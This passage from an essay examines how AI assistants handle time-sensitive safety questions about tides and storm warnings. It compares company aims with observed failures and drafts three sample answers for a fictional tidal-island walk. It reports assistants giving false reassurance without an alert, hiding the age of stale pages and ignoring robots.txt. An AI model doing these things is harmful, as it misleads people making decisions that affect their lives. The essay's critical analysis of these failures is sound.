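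Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasises character and judgement more than the Model Spec does, a contrast that Mowshowitz also draws. Anthropic asks Claude to express as much confidence as the evidence supports and to volunteer information that the user would want. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should at least give basic safety information or direct the person to emergency services, even if the business that deployed it has restricted it to other subjects. Anthropic also considers needless refusals harmful.

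The company publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps too. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, included the date and a knowledge cutoff, and instructed the model to tell users that it couldn't know about later events. That works well for news, but a model may not treat this afternoon's low tide as a "later event", since the tide goes out every day.

Google calls high-stakes searches "Your Money or Your Life" queries. In a May 2025 document about AI Overviews, quoted in The Star, the company wrote that these queries have "an even higher bar" for showing information from reliable and trustworthy sources. This standard applies to sources, and a reliable source can still be out of date.

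The table sets each company's published aim beside one observation of its models or products.

| Company | Published aim | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about | GPT-5-mini typically answered from pages about an hour old, and the answers didn't show their age |
| Anthropic | Express as much confidence as the evidence supports | Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave false reassurance in 38% of cases when it couldn't see an official alert |
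| Google | Set a higher bar for sources on high-stakes searches | Users complained of inaccurate AI Overviews during the July 2025 tsunami |

Each of these observations is an imperfect test of the rule beside it. Fadurudeen's form had no place for Claude to note what it hadn't checked, and SFGATE didn't quote the disputed Google text. GPT-5-mini can't report a page's age unless the search tool supplies it, so OpenAI would have to change the tool as well as train the model.

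### What authorities advise

The World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, promotes the idea that each country's weather service should be the single authoritative voice on weather warnings. An assistant can respect that and still pass warnings on, but it shouldn't issue its own, declare one over or make one sound milder.

Warnings about relying on AI have mostly come from people who deal with the consequences of its bad advice. The Lions Bay rescue team warned hikers against relying on ChatGPT after the rescue on Unnecessary Mountain, and Australia's foreign ministry warns travellers that AI can give incorrect visa advice. Rescuers see only the trips that go wrong, but they are right that an assistant can't observe snow conditions directly.

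Official information also has limits. An avalanche forecast rates the danger across a region, and forecasters expect skiers to judge the slope in front of them. An assistant could quote the forecast accurately, with its time of issue, and the slope could still be unsafe.

### Four positions

#### Don't use assistants for this

A tide table is free, takes a minute to read and comes from the people who calculate the tides. An assistant's answer may be wrong without looking wrong, as the swimmers at Sully Island found. When asking an assistant is only slightly more convenient and a wrong answer could kill someone, people should check the table instead.

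This is good advice for the public, but it works less well as a rule for assistants, because refusing to answer doesn't give anyone a tide table. Only half of the people in the Bangor University survey checked tide times before going to a beach, so for many the alternative to asking a chatbot is not checking at all. People are also asking chatbots for information more often. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which information seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in a year.

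As supporters of refusal can point out, people who can reach an online assistant can usually also reach the official page, but they may not know which page to open or be able to read its language. A model that runs on the phone without a connection may be the only source available. Even though it can't check the tide, it can advise against wading through moving water.

Authorities couldn't easily enforce a ban either. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away, but Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and xAI's tools don't obey it. Anthropic's tool reads the file, and the company says it complies. If a coastguard tried to block assistants this way, the main effect would be to send Claude to a less reliable website.

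#### Give general advice and refer

General advice doesn't go out of date, and an assistant that gives only general advice can't misreport a warning. Experts can review the wording once, and developers can use that wording for years. The advice also works without a connection. Users get the current facts from the body responsible for them.

Few people may click through to official sources. In a Pew Research Center study cited by Chen and colleagues, people using Google clicked a link inside an AI summary in only about 1% of cases. If 1,000 people asked about a causeway during a storm warning and clicked at that rate, about 10 would open the official page. The other 990 would have general advice that doesn't change with the weather.

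The 1% comes from Google searches in general, most of which probably had nothing to do with danger. Participants in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues clicked much more, opening a linked source for about a third of the questions, but they had agreed to take part in a study and had nothing else to do. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for people standing at a beach. A bare link would be a safe way to deliver a warning only if close to 100% of them opened it, and both figures are far below that.

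A referral is much safer if it includes an instruction for people who don't follow the link, such as "If you can't check the tide, don't cross." Some people will miss a walk that would have been safe.

#### Look up the facts and give their time

An assistant that looks up the tide and the warnings can give the deciding fact to people who would never have clicked a link to find it. It can also combine facts that official sources publish separately. An assistant could have used the tide times and heights, the local crossing rule and the weather forecast to give the two women in Bro Radio's report a single time to be back by.

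The objection is that the facts may be old and the time beside them wrong. Chen and colleagues found signs of both problems in current tools. When a page returned a server error, Anthropic's tool stopped after one attempt, while OpenAI's made between three and eight requests. None of the tools waited when a site sent an instruction to wait, so thousands of worried users could add to the load on a failing website.

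Because of these problems, an assistant that looks up a page shouldn't use it to reassure anyone if the time of the check or the time of issue is missing.

The assistant can still use a storm warning on an undated page as a reason for caution, but it should not treat the absence of a warning on such a page as good news. A walker who stays home because of an expired warning loses an afternoon. The second mistake is much worse, because it could leave the walker on an exposed causeway in a thunderstorm.

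#### Show the official alert itself

Even an up-to-date, honest summary can turn "advisory" into "nothing to worry about". Chen and colleagues point out that a website's instructions cover the page it published, not an assistant's rewritten version, so a weather service can't control how a model changes its wording. If the software displays the alert unchanged, with its area and times, the model can't soften it. The software could also refresh the display while the conversation stays open, whereas an ordinary answer doesn't update.

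Google's dedicated alert feature did something like this during the 2025 tsunami. The next morning, a reporter whose story ran in The Star searched for "tsunami" and saw a small "advisory" symbol. After the centre cancelled the advisory for the Bay Area, the symbol disappeared and the search returned only news stories. Someone searching then couldn't tell from the missing symbol whether the danger had passed or the feature had failed. A line giving the time of the cancellation would have been better.

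The larger problem is that many hazards have no alert. Authorities don't normally issue warnings for ordinary tides, yet ordinary tides strand people on Sully Island. An assistant that showed only official alerts would show the walker nothing about the sea.

The last two positions work best together. The assistant should show any official alert in the issuer's words, look up other facts such as the tide, and give the time of each. When a lookup fails or isn't possible, it should fall back on general advice with a cautious default. The first position is sensible advice for users but a poor rule for an assistant that someone has already asked.

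### A walk to a tidal island, answered three ways

Suppose it is 13:05 on Tuesday 14 July, storms are possible, and a user in Britain asks whether a family can walk out to Carrow Island this afternoon. The island, times and warning are fictional, and nobody has tested the wording of the three answers on real walkers.

Answering the question takes at least three lookups: today's low water, the local crossing rule and the weather warnings. Amani and colleagues found that when a prompt led to any searches, the median number ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. Assistants also shorten prompts when they search. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 words, but almost all of the searches had fewer than 10 to 15. For example, a search for "Carrow Island walk" would leave out "this afternoon" and "storms".

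#### With a live alert feed and a tide table

> Yes, if you leave the island by 15:00 today (Tuesday 14 July). Low water is at 14:40. The council says people can normally cross until two hours after that, but the Met Office has a yellow thunderstorm warning for this area from 16:00 to 22:00. It issued the warning at 10:32 and hadn't changed it when I checked at 13:05. Turn back straight away if you hear thunder or see water on any part of the path, even if it's before 15:00. Storms can arrive before the warning period starts, and wind can bring the sea in sooner than the tide table predicts. I can't see the causeway, so follow any closure signs, and check the Met Office warnings page again just before you cross. If the sea cuts you off, stay on the island, call 999 and ask for the coastguard. The path won't be clear again until about 01:00.

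The first line gives the family a single time to act on. If the crossing takes 15 minutes, they will be ashore 45 minutes before the warning begins and nearly an hour and a half before the path normally closes. If it takes an hour, the assistant should advise against going. The answer includes the date in case somebody reopens the conversation next week.

EasyTide's tide table would show this low water as 13:40 unless someone had switched it to British Summer Time, so the software should convert the time before the model reads it. The council's two-hour rule isn't live information, but it rarely changes, and people can check it against the signs at the causeway.

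Some cautious people would prefer the answer to be no, because a yellow warning that starts at 16:00 doesn't rule out a thunderstorm at 14:30, and a family with small children can't hurry over wet rock. The answer gives them the reasons they need to decide not to go. If the warning covered the whole afternoon, the assistant should say "No, go another day" in the first line.

#### With web pages of unknown age

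> Please don't set out yet. I found tide and weather pages, but I can't tell how old they are, so I don't know whether it's safe to cross this afternoon. One page gives a time for low tide "today" but has no date. If it's a week old, the time could be wrong by nearly six hours, so I won't rely on it. Another page shows no weather warnings but has no update time. You can find today's low water for Carrow on EasyTide and current warnings on the Met Office warnings page. Tell me what they show and I'll help you work out when to be back. If you can't check both, don't cross today. If you do go, turn back if you hear thunder or see water on the path. If the sea cuts you off, stay on the island, call 999 and ask for the coastguard.

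Before sending this answer, the assistant should try to get a fresh copy of each page. If that fails, the hardest choice is whether to mention the undated tide time. Here the assistant leaves it out, because people may remember "14:40" and forget the sentence about the missing date. A reader could fairly object that the assistant is withholding something it found, but it explains what it left out and why, and the user can reach the correct time with one click.

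If the undated weather page had shown a thunderstorm warning, the assistant should have said, "One page shows a thunderstorm warning. I can't tell whether it's still in force, so I'd assume it is until you've checked."

#### With no access

> I can't see today's tide times or weather warnings, so I can't tell you whether it's safe to cross this afternoon. Please don't go until you've checked both. Look up today's low water on EasyTide, making sure it's in British Summer Time, then check the Met Office warnings page and the crossing times on the sign at the causeway. Plan to be back on the mainland by low water, before the sea starts to rise. If there's a thunderstorm warning for this afternoon, go another day. If you can't check, stay on the mainland. If you're already on the island, come back now if the path is dry. If there's water on the path, stay on the island, call 999 and ask for the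 coastguard.

This answer is stricter than the first one, in which the assistant had live information and could fit a walk in before the storms due after 16:00. Without that information, the assistant has to give a rule that is safe on nearly any afternoon, and such a rule will sometimes cancel a walk that the first answer would have allowed. The assistant says "I can't see" rather than "I haven't checked" because it has no way to look.

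The table marks the parts of each answer.

| | Live feed and tide table | Pages of unknown age | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting advice | When to turn back; what to do if the sea cuts you off | The same | The same, and be back by low water |
| Dated facts | Low water at 14:40 on 14 July; warning issued at 10:32 and checked at 13:05 | None that the user should rely on | None |
| Not checked | The state of the causeway, and any change after 13:05 | Whether either page is current, and the causeway | The tide, the warnings and the causeway |
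| What settles it | The Met Office page just before crossing, and signs at the causeway | EasyTide and the Met Office page | EasyTide, the Met Office page and the sign |
| Turn back or stay ashore if | There is thunder or water on the path; leave the island by 15:00 in any case | There is thunder or water on the path, or either check is missing | The same, or there is a thunderstorm warning |

#### A second message from the island

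At 15:10 the user writes again: "It's lovely out here, can we stay for a picnic?" An assistant with a live feed should tell them to leave now if the path is clear, and then look for updates. The family is already ten minutes late, and fetching the warning again before replying would take time without changing the advice.

The assistant with no access can give almost the same reply. It doesn't know the time of low water, but it knows that the family is on a tidal island, that storms are possible, and that nothing shows they have checked the tide, so "Come back now if the path is dry" is still good advice.
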